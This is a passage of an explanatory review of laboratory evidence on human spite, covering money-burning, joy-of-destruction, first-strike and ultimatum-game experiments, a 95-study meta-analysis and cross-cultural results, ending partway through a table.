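# Experimental evidence on money burning, antisocial punishment and spiteful choice in humans

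## What spite is and how an experiment can isolate it

Spite is accepting a loss to oneself in order to harm another person, because one wants the harm, or the other's lower position, for its own sake. Economists and psychologists study it mainly through small games for real money, in which a participant may pay to reduce someone else's earnings and gets no money in return. Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2025), in *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, pooled 95 such studies with 24,086 participants and found that people destroyed earnings in about 30 percent of the cases where they could, though their motives are harder to establish.

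Suppose two strangers each have 10 dollars, and one of them can pay 1 dollar to destroy 5 of the other's. Paying would leave the payer with 9 dollars and the other with 5, so anyone who cares only about their own money would not pay. *The Moral Costs of Nastiness* (Abbink and Herrmann, 2009) reports a similar game, except that both players could destroy the other's money.

Someone may pay to destroy a stranger's money for several reasons, which all look the same in the data. The payer may simply want the stranger to lose, or may want to finish ahead, 9 to 5, rather than tie. If the stranger can destroy too, the payer may expect an attack and strike first, which economists call pre-emptive retaliation. If the two have met in an earlier round, the payment may be revenge or an attempt to change what the stranger does next. If the stranger has broken a rule that others keep, the payer may be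 enforcing it. A payer who started out poorer may want to make the outcome more equal. The payer may also be bored or curious about what the button does, or may have misread the instructions.

### A definition by motive

Evolutionary biologists define spite differently, as an act that lowers the lifetime fitness (roughly, the number of surviving offspring) of both the actor and the recipient. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, analyse it using Hamilton's rule, under which natural selection favours a trait when −C + RB > 0. Here C is the fitness the actor loses, B is the effect on the recipient's fitness and R is their genetic relatedness. In spite, C is positive and B is negative, so selection can favour it only if R is also negative, which means the actor must share fewer genes with the victim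 than with the bystanders who benefit from the victim's loss. If the actor loses one offspring and the victim loses five, R must be below −0.2. Patel and colleagues show that indiscriminate harm to neighbours can never meet this condition. Holding a larger territory than needed, which some earlier theorists called spiteful, is selfish in their analysis because the holder's own offspring benefit from the reduced competition.

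None of this depends on what the actor wants. Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, therefore separate evolutionary spite, which they think is extraordinarily rare, from psychological spite, which harms both sides in the short term but may benefit the actor later. For example, a man who ruins a rival out of malice acts from psychological spite, even if he later benefits because others avoid crossing him. Watson and colleagues also use motive to distinguish spite from punishment. A punisher harms someone to change that person's behaviour, whereas a spiteful person wants the harm itself.

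*The Psychology of Spite and the Measurement of Spitefulness* (Marcus, Zeigler-Hill and colleagues, 2014) compares definitions from biology, game theory, economics, psychoanalysis and law. It keeps the requirement that a spiteful act harm the person who commits it, because this separates spite from sadism and ordinary aggression. Philosophers have not always included this requirement. Aristotle, quoted in *I'll Show You* (Thomason, 2020), described the spiteful person as someone who blocks what another wants purely so that the other goes without, and who gains nothing by it, but he did not mention harm to the spiteful person. Thomason defines spite as defiance of a command, as when Warner Brothers animators made a cartoon with camels in it after their producer banned camels. Experiments with money do not test spite in that sense.

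One motive that is hard to distinguish from spite is the desire for higher rank. Marcus and colleagues cite a game theorist's definition under which it is spiteful to prefer 4 for oneself and 1 for the other person over 5 each. Someone with that preference might be just as happy to get ahead by earning more, in which case the other's loss is only a means. In a two-player game, paying to reduce the other player's earnings also raises one's own relative standing, so an experimenter cannot tell from the choice alone which the player wanted.

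Experimenters who look for "pure" nastiness mean the unprovoked kind, so they treat revenge as a rival explanation to remove. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, is about AI systems but gives a general definition of spite as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate others' preferences, at least under some conditions. It counts vengefulness as one form, alongside spite towards everyone and spite towards a particular group, and excludes punishment that merely serves some further purpose. Including vengefulness seems right, because an avenger who would want the wrongdoer to suffer even if nothing came of it wants harm for its own sake.

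### The games

In the simplest game, the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the division. Dictators give away about 28 percent on average, according to a survey of results that Watson and colleagues cite. The game measures generosity and mostly serves as a comparison.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. A responder who refuses 2 out of 20 gives up 2 to cost the proposer 18. This looks as much like spite as like a stand against unfairness. For this reason, *Short- and long-run goals in ultimatum bargaining* warns researchers against building theories of norm enforcement on such rejections.

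In the public goods game, each member of a group receives money and decides how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and shares out equally. With four members and a multiplier of 1.6, every dollar contributed returns 40 cents to each member, so the group gains 60 cents and the contributor loses 60. Many versions add a second stage in which members can pay to fine one another. Most fines fit the idea that people punish free-riders, but some members pay to fine people who contributed as much as they did or more, which researchers call antisocial punishment. Even antisocial punishment is hard to interpret. Karakostas and colleagues left games with a single punishment stage out of their pooled analysis, partly because a player who fines an average contributor may be nasty or may hope to get a larger contribution next time.

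Destruction games drop the cooperative part. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) traces the money-burning game to a 2001 experiment by Zizzo and Oswald. Players earned money, some received an undeserved gift, and then everyone could pay to burn the others' earnings. The joy-of-destruction game has nearly the same rules but gives players equal endowments.

All these games share a few features. One-shot play means that the players meet only once. Anonymity means that they cannot find out who the other was. The punishment ratio compares what the punisher pays with what the target loses. It is 1 to 5 in the opening example and 1 to 3 in many punishment experiments. Under the strategy method, participants say in advance what they would do in every possible case, and the experimenter carries out their choice for the case that occurs. This yields more data per person,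 but Karakostas and colleagues find that it also raises measured destruction.

### Taking motives away one at a time

Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, designed the first joy-of-destruction game to remove people's usual reasons for burning money. Destroying money brought no gain, and neither player had done anything to deserve a penalty. Both players could expect the same endowment, so an egalitarian had no initial gap to close, and someone who dislikes inequality in either direction should refuse to turn 10 and 10 into 9 and 5. Players earned their money by rating magazine advertisements, a long task that also gave them something to do besides deciding whether to destroy. In one condition, the hidden treatment, chance could also destroy money, so a victim usually could not tell who was responsible.

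The design still did not rule out other motives. Abbink and Sadrieh noted that players might destroy money to raise their relative standing, or because they expected an attack and wanted to strike first. Pairs also stayed together for up to ten rounds, so players could retaliate. Destroying money was free, so it did not count as spite under the stricter definition.

Later experimenters closed these gaps separately. One-shot play removes deterrence and revenge, since there is no later round in which the victim could behave better and no earlier round to avenge. Unilateral destruction, where only one player can destroy, removes fear as a motive. Charging for destruction screens out people who would harm a stranger only if it were free, and there may be many of them. Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026), in *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, found that 72 percent of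 the participants who never punished anyone said they would have reduced somebody's bonus if it had been free.

A one-shot game removes the payoff from deterrence but not necessarily the impulse to deter. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, discuss the possibility that people bring to the laboratory a psychology that evolved where interactions repeat and others watch. If so, a participant may punish a cheat in a one-shot game for the same reasons as in daily life. A safer way to isolate spite is to use a target who has done nothing that would provoke punishment.

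Concern for rank is the hardest motive to rule out. As Raihani and Bshary point out, the fee in these games is usually smaller than the fine, so anyone who punishes also improves their position relative to the target. A fee-to-fine ratio of 1 to 1 removes this advantage. If the player in the opening example could pay 1 only to destroy 1, both players would end with 9, and a person who cared about being ahead would have no reason to pay.

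Claessens and colleagues combined several of these steps. They gave 2,010 people in Britain and the United States six one-shot games in which another player either took 20 pence from someone or did nothing. Using the strategy method, participants said whether they would pay 10 pence to reduce that player's money in each case. The reduction was 30 pence, except in the fourth game, where it was 10. The table gives the amounts in pence, with the participant's first.

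| Game | After a theft | After punishing | Motives that predict paying after a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief stays poorer | 50, 30 | 40, 0 | Deterrence, norm enforcement, revenge, competition |
| Theft makes them equal | 50, 50 | 40, 20 | The same, and wanting to end up with more |
| Computer makes the choice | 50, 50 | 40, 20 | Revenge, competition, wanting to end up with more |
| Ratio of 1 to 1 | 50, 50 | 40, 40 | Deterrence, norm enforcement, revenge |
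| Thief ends up richer | 50, 70 | 40, 40 | Deterrence, norm enforcement, revenge, competition, levelling |
| Theft from a third person | 100, 90 (victim 50) | 90, 60 (victim 50) | Norm enforcement, competition, levelling |

"Competition" here means punishing whenever doing so improves one's relative position, even if the other player took nothing. Antisocial punishment, as Claessens and colleagues define it, means punishing only when the other player took nothing. No participant followed that pattern in all six games. Some did pay to punish players who had taken nothing, but they did so no less often in the game with the 1 to 1 ratio, where punishing could not improve their relative position, so competition alone does not explain their choices. By far the most common pattern was never to punish, which 873 people followed exactly.

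### What a destroyer gets out of it

Jeon and Mago put the motives into one utility function, a formula that adds up everything a player might care about. With d equal to 1 if the player destroys and 0 if not, it amounts to:

U = own money + s(own money, other's money) + α·d + β·(damage done) + r·d

The first term is what the player takes home. The second, s, is how much the player minds or enjoys the difference between their own earnings and the other's, and covers both inequity aversion and a taste for being ahead. The α term is satisfaction from the act of destroying, and is the same whether the victim loses 1 or 5. The β term grows with the amount the victim loses. The last, r, is reciprocity, which makes destruction more attractive to someone who has been attacked or expects to be.

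In the opening example, destruction costs 1 and removes 5, so the player pays if the change in s + α + 5β + r exceeds 1. Experiments can be designed to set some of these terms to zero. If there was no earlier attack and there can be no future one, r drops out. If the players have equal endowments and destruction costs as much as it removes, the gap between them does not change, so s should drop out too, at least if only the gap matters.

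Of the two remaining terms, β is better evidence of spite than α because it depends on the victim's loss. Jeon and Mago treat α as the intrinsic joy of destruction, but a bored or curious participant who likes pressing the button also has a positive α. An experimenter could look for β by holding the price at 1 and raising the damage, which should make a spiteful player keener to destroy but not affect someone who just likes pressing the button. However, it should also make a player who wants to be ahead keener, because more damage widens the gap between that player and the victim.

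### Reading the leftover

In most unilateral games, some people still pay; Jeon and Mago report rates from zero to about 15 percent. Attributing these choices to spite is an argument by elimination, so its strength depends on how complete the list of alternative explanations is.

Karakostas and colleagues raise an alternative explanation that changing the payoffs cannot rule out. When the only options are to destroy or do nothing, people may destroy because they came to the experiment to do something. Jeon and Mago cite an experiment by Müller and colleagues in which a parallel activity significantly reduced destruction, which is consistent with this explanation. The range of options may also matter. Watson and colleagues let participants pay the same price either to lower or to raise a partner's score, and about 8 percent lowered it while two thirds raised it.

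Even those 8 percent (29 people) are not all clear cases of spite. Watson and colleagues asked participants afterwards what they had done. Of the 16 spiteful players who answered, 9 correctly said that they had reduced the partner's score, while 61 of the 71 who had changed nothing described their choice correctly. The other 7 spiteful players may have misunderstood the game or been ashamed. They rated their own understanding about as highly as everyone else did, but that does not show which explanation is right. Participants may also doubt that the victim is real. In the study by Claessens and colleagues, 62 percent said they thought their decisions had real consequences for others.

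Comparisons between conditions are better evidence than any single rate of destruction. As Karakostas and colleagues note, a wish simply to do something cannot explain why destruction varies between treatments. In Abbink and Herrmann's one-shot game, destruction rose when chance could be blamed for it. Curiosity is a poor explanation for such a rise, because a curious person has no need to hide. People who destroy only when they can hide it seem to know that they are doing something nasty. But a player who destroys first out of fear might also want to hide it, so the hidden treatment is most informative when the victim cannot destroy anything.

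An experiment that removes envy, grievance and fear could also underestimate spite. A participant has little reason to be spiteful towards an anonymous stranger who has done nothing, owns nothing extra and poses no threat. Outside the laboratory, people tend to direct spite at former spouses, neighbours and rivals, mostly because of the motives that the experiment removes.

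## Money-burning and joy-of-destruction games

The experiment that started this line of research did not rule out envy, grievance or fear as motives. Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, seated 116 people, mostly students at Warwick University, in groups of four at computers with screens between them. In each of ten initial betting rounds, players received some money and chose how much of it to bet, with a one-in-three chance of winning twice the stake and a two-in-three chance of losing it. Two players in each group received 130 units of an experimental currency per round, and the other two received 100. The favoured pair then got a gift of 500 units. Everyone knew that these two were favoured because their surnames came early in the alphabet. By the end, the favoured players had about 11 pounds each and the others about 6.

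In the burning stage, each player could pay to destroy any part of any other player's money. Destroying one unit cost 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 or 0.25 units, depending on the session. All four players decided at the same time, and only once. Before deciding, they could press a button to see the result of a trial choice. The instructions used the neutral word "eliminate".

Zizzo and Oswald report that 62.5 percent of the players burned money and that the average player lost 48.7 percent of their earnings this way. The first figure needs a small correction, because 62.5 percent of the 116 Warwick participants would be 72.5 people. It is exactly 85 out of 136, the total when five extra sessions in Oxford are included. Other percentages in the paper imply that 76 people burned money at Warwick (66 percent), which leaves 9 of the 20 at Oxford (45 percent). Confusion explains little of the burning, since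 62 percent of the remaining Warwick participants had burned money when Zizzo and Oswald left out ten who seemed to have misunderstood the game.

The decision to burn was unrelated to the price, although the experimenters had expected a price of 0.25 to stop most burning. The average amount burned did fall, from about 940 units at the three lower prices to 525 at 0.25, but at that highest price players were still giving up nearly 15 percent of their own earnings to burn. Economists would normally take such a weak response to price as a sign of a strong desire to burn. That reading calls for some caution because the lower prices were close to nothing. At 0.02, a player could wipe out a balance of 11 pounds for 22 pence. The experimenters also raised any negative final balance to zero, so a player who expected to lose everything could burn for free. Burners and non-burners went bankrupt about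 equally often, which is somewhat reassuring, but nobody measured who expected to go bankrupt, which is what matters here.

Burners tended to target richer players. Most burned at least as much money from the richest of the other three players as from the second richest, and at least as much from the second richest as from the poorest, a pattern Zizzo and Oswald call rank egalitarianism. Richer players have more to burn, so even random burning would produce some correlation between wealth and losses, but the correlation was far weaker in simulations of random burning than in the experiment.

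Burning also depended on how the victims had got their money. Disadvantaged players burned roughly one unit more for every extra unit that a favoured player had received arbitrarily, but responded much less to money won by betting. Favoured players did the opposite, responding about twice as strongly to winnings as to gifts. Zizzo and Oswald suspect that the favoured players expected the others to attack and were retaliating in advance. One favoured player, who had won the most money, wrote of expecting to be "fried by the other players" and so frying them first. The design makes it impossible to tell how much of the burning came from envy and how much from a sense of injustice, because nearly all the rich players had also received undeserved gifts.

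### One decision that counts

A small change to the rules removes the reason to retaliate in advance. In Zizzo's (2000) Oxford experiment, reported in *Money Burning and Stealing in the Laboratory*, all four players chose whose money to burn, but the computer then picked one player at random, carried out only that player's choices and charged only that player for them. If a player's choices took effect, nobody else could burn that player's money, so there was nothing to retaliate against.

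Of the 71 people whose choices Zizzo analysed, 48 percent burned money, destroying about 6.60 pounds each. The rate in the original game was 62.5 percent, but the drop may reflect the improved instructions Zizzo had introduced in the meantime as well as the removal of fear. A fairer comparison is with the 20 people who played the original game in Oxford at about the same time, with the improved instructions. Nine of them (45 percent) burned, which gives no sign that fear explained much of the burning. This comparison is rough, because the group was very small and everyone in it faced the highest price.

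Favoured players burned as often as the others in this version (47 and 49 percent), although they had no attack to anticipate. This counts against the idea that favoured players burn mainly in anticipation of an attack. It fits better with people at every level disliking the player above them, or the way that player got there. Either motive can make someone pay to harm a stranger, even if they don't enjoy the harm for its own sake.

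### Destruction between equals

Players destroy each other's money even when they start equal, so dislike of inequality cannot be the whole explanation. In Abbink and Sadrieh's first joy-of-destruction game, a player could destroy up to 80 cents of the partner's money in each round. In the hidden treatment, players could also lose up to 1.60 euros at random, so only a very large loss proved that the partner had contributed to it. Players destroyed money in 8.5 percent of decisions in the open treatment and 39.4 percent in the hidden treatment.

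In the open treatment, victims retaliated at once, and destruction soon faded. It jumped again in the last round, when the victim could no longer respond. Abbink and Sadrieh conclude that fear of retaliation, rather than kindness, had held people back. A last-round jump may not be typical, since Karakostas and colleagues looked for one in 16 papers with round-by-round data and found none. In the hidden treatment, a player's losses in one round did not predict how much that player destroyed in the next, which counts against revenge as the motive. Players with low earnings also did not destroy noticeably more than others.

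Abbink and Sadrieh call the remaining motive a pleasure in being nasty. Free destruction and the small sample both weaken that interpretation. The 40 students formed only 20 fixed pairs across both treatments. Partners can influence each other, so the effective sample size is closer to 20 than to the several hundred decisions behind the percentages.

Abbink and Herrmann charged players for destroying another player's money and had them meet only once. According to Jeon and Mago, 10 percent of the players destroyed money in the open treatment and 25.8 percent in the hidden one. In the hidden treatment, the other player's money might have vanished anyway, in which case paying to destroy it did no extra harm. Someone who wanted to cause harm and weighed the cost should have found this a worse bargain, yet more people paid, presumably because the loss could be blamed on chance.

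Not all the evidence supports that explanation. Across the studies that Karakostas and colleagues pooled, whether the victim could tell who was responsible made no clear difference to destruction. People destroyed less often when other participants could see them, but only four treatments tested this.

In Abbink and Herrmann's experiment, 85.7 percent of the players who destroyed money in the open treatment expected the other player to do the same, as did 56.3 percent in the hidden treatment. Combined with the overall destruction rates, these shares imply that between 1 and 2 percent of all players in the open treatment destroyed money without expecting to lose any to the other player, compared with about 11 percent in the hidden treatment. These figures give a better idea of how much destruction might be spite. Most of the increase between treatments therefore came from people who did not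 report expecting to lose money this way.

The other destroyers' expectations are harder to interpret. Someone who has just paid to hurt a stranger may report expecting the worst as an excuse, or may assume that other people are similar. Even players who sincerely expected to lose money could not protect it by burning the other player's, because both chose at the same moment. A player who burned in anticipation was taking revenge early, and if revenge counts as wanting harm for its own sake, "pre-emptive retaliation" in this game is not entirely free of spite.

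### When only one player can destroy

If people enjoy being nasty, they should still destroy the other player's money when that player cannot attack. Experiments that tested this have produced conflicting results.

*Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014) used a game in which striking first protects the striker. Two players built up earnings over many rounds, and in any round either could "deactivate" the other. The victim lost everything earned so far, earned much less afterwards and could no longer strike back. According to Jeon and Mago, when both players had this power, 77.8 percent of cases ended in destruction, mostly in the first round. Pairs that got through the first round came to trust each other and destroyed much less. When only one player had the power, nobody used it. Abbink and de Haan summarise this as an absence of nastiness together with a strong fear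 of it.

Simunovic and colleagues (2013) obtained nearly the same result with a simpler, one-round game. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi, 2017) describes the rules. Two players each had 1,500 yen and 60 seconds to press a button. Whoever pressed first paid 100 yen, took 1,000 away from the other and disabled the other's button. If neither pressed, both kept their money. Almost half of the players attacked when both had a working button, but only one of 26 did when the other player had no working button. Jeon and Mago add that most of those who had attacked chose to defend themselves instead when they had that option.

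Mifune and colleagues ran the two-sided game again with 176 students in Hokkaido, and this time only 19.3 percent attacked. They had lowered the damage from 1,000 yen to 500, which gave players less to fear, and they present the result as further evidence that fear rather than spite drives attacks. But the change also gave spiteful players less reason to attack, since an attack that cost 100 yen now did half as much harm. The study had no one-sided condition, so the lower rate is consistent with either motive.

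Other one-sided experiments do find destruction. Jeon and Mago cite Kessler and colleagues (2012), whose participants destroyed in 15.5 percent of cases when only they had the power to, and Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), who found a rate of about 11 percent among Americans playing online who knew nothing about the other person. The highest rate comes from a later experiment with the button game, *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior*, in which 32.4 percent attacked when only one player could and 56.5 percent when both could.

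Some of this disagreement may be chance. Simunovic and colleagues found one attacker out of 26, or 4 percent, but a sample that small gives a very imprecise estimate. If 11 percent of people were willing to attack a harmless stranger, a group of 26 would contain at most one such person about a fifth of the time. The result is therefore compatible with the one from Chowdhury and colleagues, but much harder to reconcile with 32 percent.

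The experiments also differed in the cost of destruction. It was free in the experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues, so some of their 11 percent might not have paid to do it. The damage was also far greater in the first-strike game, and someone who might enjoy taking a little of a stranger's money could still be unwilling to destroy everything the stranger had worked for.

The experiments also differ in what else a participant could do. Abbink and de Haan's players had work to do in every round, and none of them attacked without a threat. In the button game, a player could only press the button or wait. *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior* also had its participants play a version with a second, defensive button. With that button available, attacks in the one-sided condition fell from 32.4 to 16.9 percent. Another 11.3 percent of participants pressed the defensive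 button, although nobody could attack them. They were not being spiteful, so presumably they had misunderstood the situation or just wanted to press something. The same may be true of some of the attackers.

With the defensive button available, the attack rate was also about the same whether or not the other player could attack (13.0 and 16.9 percent, difference not significant). So fear no longer added to the number of attacks once people could protect themselves. The remaining attack rate is in the same range as the results from Kessler and from Chowdhury. Americans who imagined playing the one-sided game in *War or Peace?* also rated themselves unlikely to attack, although an imagined choice is weak evidence about a real one.

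Destruction without provocation or threat seems to be real but uncommon. Perhaps a tenth of people destroy when it costs them little, and possibly almost none do when it is costly, the damage is severe and they have other options. The "pleasure of being nasty" is one explanation for that tenth, but the near-zero results are hard to reconcile with the idea that this pleasure is a general human trait.

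### Averages over 95 studies

The much larger figure of 30 percent comes from the pooled analysis by Karakostas and colleagues. They collected experiments from 2000 to 2020 in 38 countries and excluded ultimatum games, hypothetical choices and designs in which destruction was the most profitable strategy. They divided the results into 359 observations, each usually one treatment or one type of player within a treatment. Slightly more than half of the studies, with about 16,800 participants, were money-burning or joy-of-destruction games. The averages below count each observation equally, whatever its size.

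| Game | Studies | Opportunities in which players destroyed | Share of the maximum destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendetta games | 3 | 60% | 51% |
| Contests | 9 | 48% | 15% |
| First-strike and mobbing games | 4 | 39% | 39% |
| Joy-of-destruction games | 23 | 34% | 29% |
| Allocation games | 8 | 25% | 21% |
| Money-burning games | 28 | 23% | 16% |
| Cooperation games with counter-punishment | 20 | 14% | 6% |
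| All | 95 | 30% | 20% |

In a vendetta game, two players take turns and can steal from each other at a cost. The game ends when two turns pass without a theft or nothing is left to steal. In a mobbing game, group members nominate a victim, and anyone named by all the others loses everything. Allocation games are variants of the dictator game in which the dictator can leave the other person worse off than necessary. The cooperation games at the bottom of the table let players punish each other and then punish the punishers.

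Karakostas and colleagues calculated the 30 percent in the last row by dividing the number of decisions to destroy by the number of chances to do so, which means it is not the share of people who are spiteful. Suppose 100 people have ten chances each. The rate is 30 percent whether 30 of them destroy money every time or all 100 do so three times. About a third of the observations come from repeated games, where this ambiguity arises. The problem is worse in vendetta games, because one theft can set off a long exchange that adds to both players' counts, and a player who only retaliated then looks as destructive as the one who started it.

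Even in a one-shot game, a player who destroyed money may have been afraid or may have thought the other player didn't deserve it. In a quarter of the observations, destruction was free. Researchers design treatments to find out what provokes destruction, and rates in individual treatments ranged from zero to 88 percent, so the average depends heavily on which provocations they studied. Karakostas and colleagues say that the figures for particular games are more useful than the overall one. They also found that aspects of the method, such as whether a study is run online, affect the rates.

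In the table, players destroyed more often in joy-of-destruction games, where they start equal, than in money-burning games, most of which involve inequality. Karakostas and colleagues had predicted that disadvantaged players would destroy the most, but did not find this. They suggest that richer players destroy less because they have less reason to attack, and that poorer players who expect this hold back in return. Unrecorded differences between the studies could also explain the pattern. The comparison is a reason not to assume that envy of a larger sum is the main motive for money burning.

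### Money that people think is undeserved

The source of the money may matter more than the amount. Karakostas and colleagues counted a procedure as fair if players started equal or earned equal returns for equal effort, and estimated that fair procedures lower the frequency of destruction by about 9 percentage points. That estimate depends on adjusting for other differences between studies. Without adjustment, players destroyed money slightly more often on average under fair procedures (31 percent) than under unfair ones (26 percent).

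Experiments that change only the procedure are therefore more convincing. Zizzo ran one in which players could redistribute money as well as burn it. In some sessions, two players received the usual arbitrary gifts. In others, the two most successful bettors won prizes that made the distribution at least as unequal. According to Zizzo and Oswald, participants treated one another significantly worse when the advantage was arbitrary. Winning a bet is also mostly luck, so an equal chance of winning was apparently enough to make players treat one another better.

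Rewarding some people's work and ignoring other people's is more provoking. Grosch and Rau (2020), in *Procedural Unfair Wage Differentials and Their Effects on Unethical Behavior*, had participants do a task, then paid a random half according to performance and the rest nothing, however well they had done. The unpaid workers could then destroy the earnings of paid coworkers, who had not chosen the pay rule. They destroyed significantly more than unpaid workers in two comparison groups, one where everybody's pay depended on performance and one where everybody's pay was arbitrary.

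In the comparison groups, the unpaid workers who destroyed the most tended to be those who already disliked inequality. Under the discriminatory rule, nearly all the unpaid workers destroyed a lot, whatever their attitude to inequality and whether or not they thought the earners deserved their pay. Jeon and Mago interpret this as protest. If so, the protest harmed an innocent person and not the experimenters who had made the rule.

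Related experiments mostly agree. In an experiment by Fehr (2018), described by Karakostas and colleagues, some participants could inflate their own performance. Others burned substantially more money only when the inequality came from a process that was both unfair and hidden. In work by Gangadharan and colleagues (2021), which Jeon and Mago review, low-income players burned less when they could move up, particularly through effort rather than luck. But deserving their income does not always protect people from having it burned. Jeon and Mago also report that 55 percent of a sample of Bolivian farmers burned money, and that the more productive farmers were more likely to be targets.

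*Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026) applied the same idea to people who get help from a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. One group of people earned money by counting small pictures, such as frogs scattered among pieces of broccoli, in five crowded grids worth 20 pence each. Some of them could press a button to see a correct answer from a language model. Then 491 other people, a representative sample of the British population, decided how much of these workers' bonuses to destroy. Each had 40 pence to spend or keep, and each penny spent destroyed five.

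Participants destroyed, on average, about 10 percent of the bonus of a worker who had no access to the model. They destroyed 14 percent if the worker had used it on one grid, and the figure rose with each further use, reaching 36 percent for a worker who had used it on all five. Destroying that much meant giving up about 7 pence on average. Half of the participants destroyed 20 percent or less of the heaviest user's bonus, while others destroyed all of it.

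Every target had answered all five grids correctly and earned the same 1 pound, so the increase from 10 to 36 percent cannot come from envy of a larger sum. A general taste for harm does not explain it, because someone who simply liked destroying money could do so at the same price whoever had earned it. Participants rated heavy users as lazier, and those who gave higher laziness ratings also destroyed more. Niszczota and Grützner conclude that people were punishing a reward without effort. That seems right, though the workers had broken no rule, since the experimenters had offered them the button. No group used another shortcut, such as a printed answer sheet, so the experiment cannot separate dislike of unearned money from dislike of AI.

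Suspicion had a smaller effect. Workers who said they had never used the model lost 11.5 percent, compared with 9.7 percent for those whom participants knew had not used it. Workers who said they used it every time lost slightly less than those whose use was on record. Participants who regularly used language models increased their punishment less steeply as a worker's use rose.

Participants destroyed 10 percent of the bonuses of workers who had no access to the model. Those workers had taken no shortcut and could not retaliate, and destroying their money cost the participants something, so this is another one-sided test, and its result is far from zero. More than half of the participants destroyed nothing in this case, so a minority did all the destroying. Some of that minority may have been spiteful. But each participant decided 13 times how much of a bonus to destroy, and the repetition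 may have led a few to stop treating "none" as the obvious answer.

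## Rejected offers in the ultimatum game, from students to small-scale societies

A responder who rejects an offer in the ultimatum game pays to destroy someone else's money, as a money burner does, but is reacting to something the other person has done. Rejecting an offer of 2 out of 10 costs the responder 2 and the proposer 8, a punishment ratio of 1 to 4. The ratio changes with the offer. Rejecting 1 costs the proposer 9, rejecting 5 costs both players the same, and rejecting 8 costs the responder four times as much as the proposer.

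These ratios show what a responder would do out of spite alone. Suppose a responder cares only about their own money and the proposer's loss, and would give up at most β units to make the proposer lose one. They would reject an offer of x out of 10 when β(10 − x) > x, so they would refuse 2 if β is above 0.25, 5 if it is above 1, and 8 only if it is above 4. Anyone spiteful enough to refuse 8 should therefore refuse every smaller offer too. Real responders mostly refuse low offers and accept higher ones, which fits a moderate β, but people who were angry about an unfair offer or unwilling to end up with less than the proposer would do the same.

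Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40 percent of the money on average, and responders rejected 16 percent of offers. The rejection rate understates how willing people are to refuse, because most proposers avoid offers likely to be rejected. Most responders reject offers as low as 20 percent, according to *Social preferences across different populations*, a later meta-analysis.

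The share of the money matters more to responders than the amount. Oosterbeek and colleagues estimate that enlarging an average pot by 48 percent reduces rejections only as much as raising the offer by one percentage point. With a pot of 10 dollars and an offer of 40 percent, the larger pot would give the responder an extra 1.92 dollars, while the higher offer would give an extra 10 cents. They also find that rejection was about 13 percentage points more common under the strategy method.

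### Offers the proposer did not choose

Sally Blount (1995) tested whether responders care who chose the division. They named the lowest amount they would accept out of 10 dollars, which averaged 2.91 dollars when the other player had chosen the division and 1.20 when a computer had drawn it at random. Refusing a given division took the same amount from the other player in both cases, so responders who only wanted someone to lose money had no reason to accept less from the computer. Most of the willingness to refuse therefore seems to have depended on the other player having chosen the division. The rest could have been spite, or a dislike of ending up with less than someone who was not to blame for the division.

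Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) gave proposers two options, one of which was always to keep 8 and give 2. When the other option was an even split, 44 percent of responders refused the 2. The rate fell to 27 percent when the alternative was to keep 2 and give 8, and to 18 percent when the proposer had no real alternative. When the alternative was to keep everything, which made giving 2 the more generous option, 9 percent still refused.

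In all four conditions, refusing cost the responder 2 and the proposer 8. A taste for harming people regardless of what they have done would be present in every condition, so it can explain at most the 9 percent who refused in the last one. Even that is probably too high, since those responders may also have refused because the proposer would get four times as much as they would. The figure is close to the share of people who destroy a harmless stranger's money in one-sided games, which is about a tenth.

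The other refusals depended on what the proposer could have offered instead, which suggests anger or a wish to uphold fairness. They could still be spiteful, since vengefulness is a form of spite. Varying the proposer's options can show that a refusal was provoked, but not whether the responder was taking revenge or enforcing a rule.

In the impunity game, a responder who refuses an offer gets nothing, and the proposer still keeps their share. Bolton and Zwick (1995) found that responders accepted almost everything. Yamagishi and colleagues (2009) found that roughly a third turned down very unequal offers, even when the proposer would never find out. These refusals hurt only the responder and made the outcome more unequal, so pride is a more likely motive than spite or a wish for equality. Pride may also account for some refusals in the ordinary game, with the proposer's loss as a side effect.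 But refusals are clearly less common in the impunity game, so many responders in the ordinary game must care whether the proposer loses money too.

### Fifteen societies

Most of these experiments used students in rich countries. In *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, Henrich, McElreath and colleagues (2006) ran the ultimatum game and two others with 1,762 adults from 15 populations on five continents. Participants included Hadza foragers in Tanzania, Samburu herders in Kenya, fishing communities in Colombia, wage workers in Accra and students at Emory University in the United States. The pot was about a day's local wage. The experimenters used the strategy method, with offers from nothing to the whole pot in steps of 10 percent. Participants had to answer at least two test questions in a row correctly before they could play.

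In every population, fewer people refused as the offer rose from nothing to half, but refusal rates varied greatly between populations. Fewer than 15 percent of responders refused a tenth of the pot in five populations, while more than 60 percent did in four others. The paper also gives an overall refusal rate of 56.5 percent for this offer, which is too high for those figures. Even if everyone had refused in the four populations with the most refusals, 60 percent in the next six and 15 percent in the other five, the average would be below 56. The 56.5 percent may be the share who accepted. A proposer who knew the local refusal rates would have earned the most by offering 10 percent in eight populations and half in two.

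*Homo Æqualis* (Barr, Wallace and colleagues, 2009) gives averages from the same experiments. The table shows 11 of the populations, with all figures as percentages of the pot. The last column comes from the third-party punishment game, described below.

| Population | Offer made | Lowest offer accepted | Highest offer accepted | Lowest offer not fined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samburu (Kenya) | 35 | 6 | 97 | 22 |
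| Yasawa (Fiji) | 40 | 6 | 95 | 7 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 27 | 7 | 100 | 4 |
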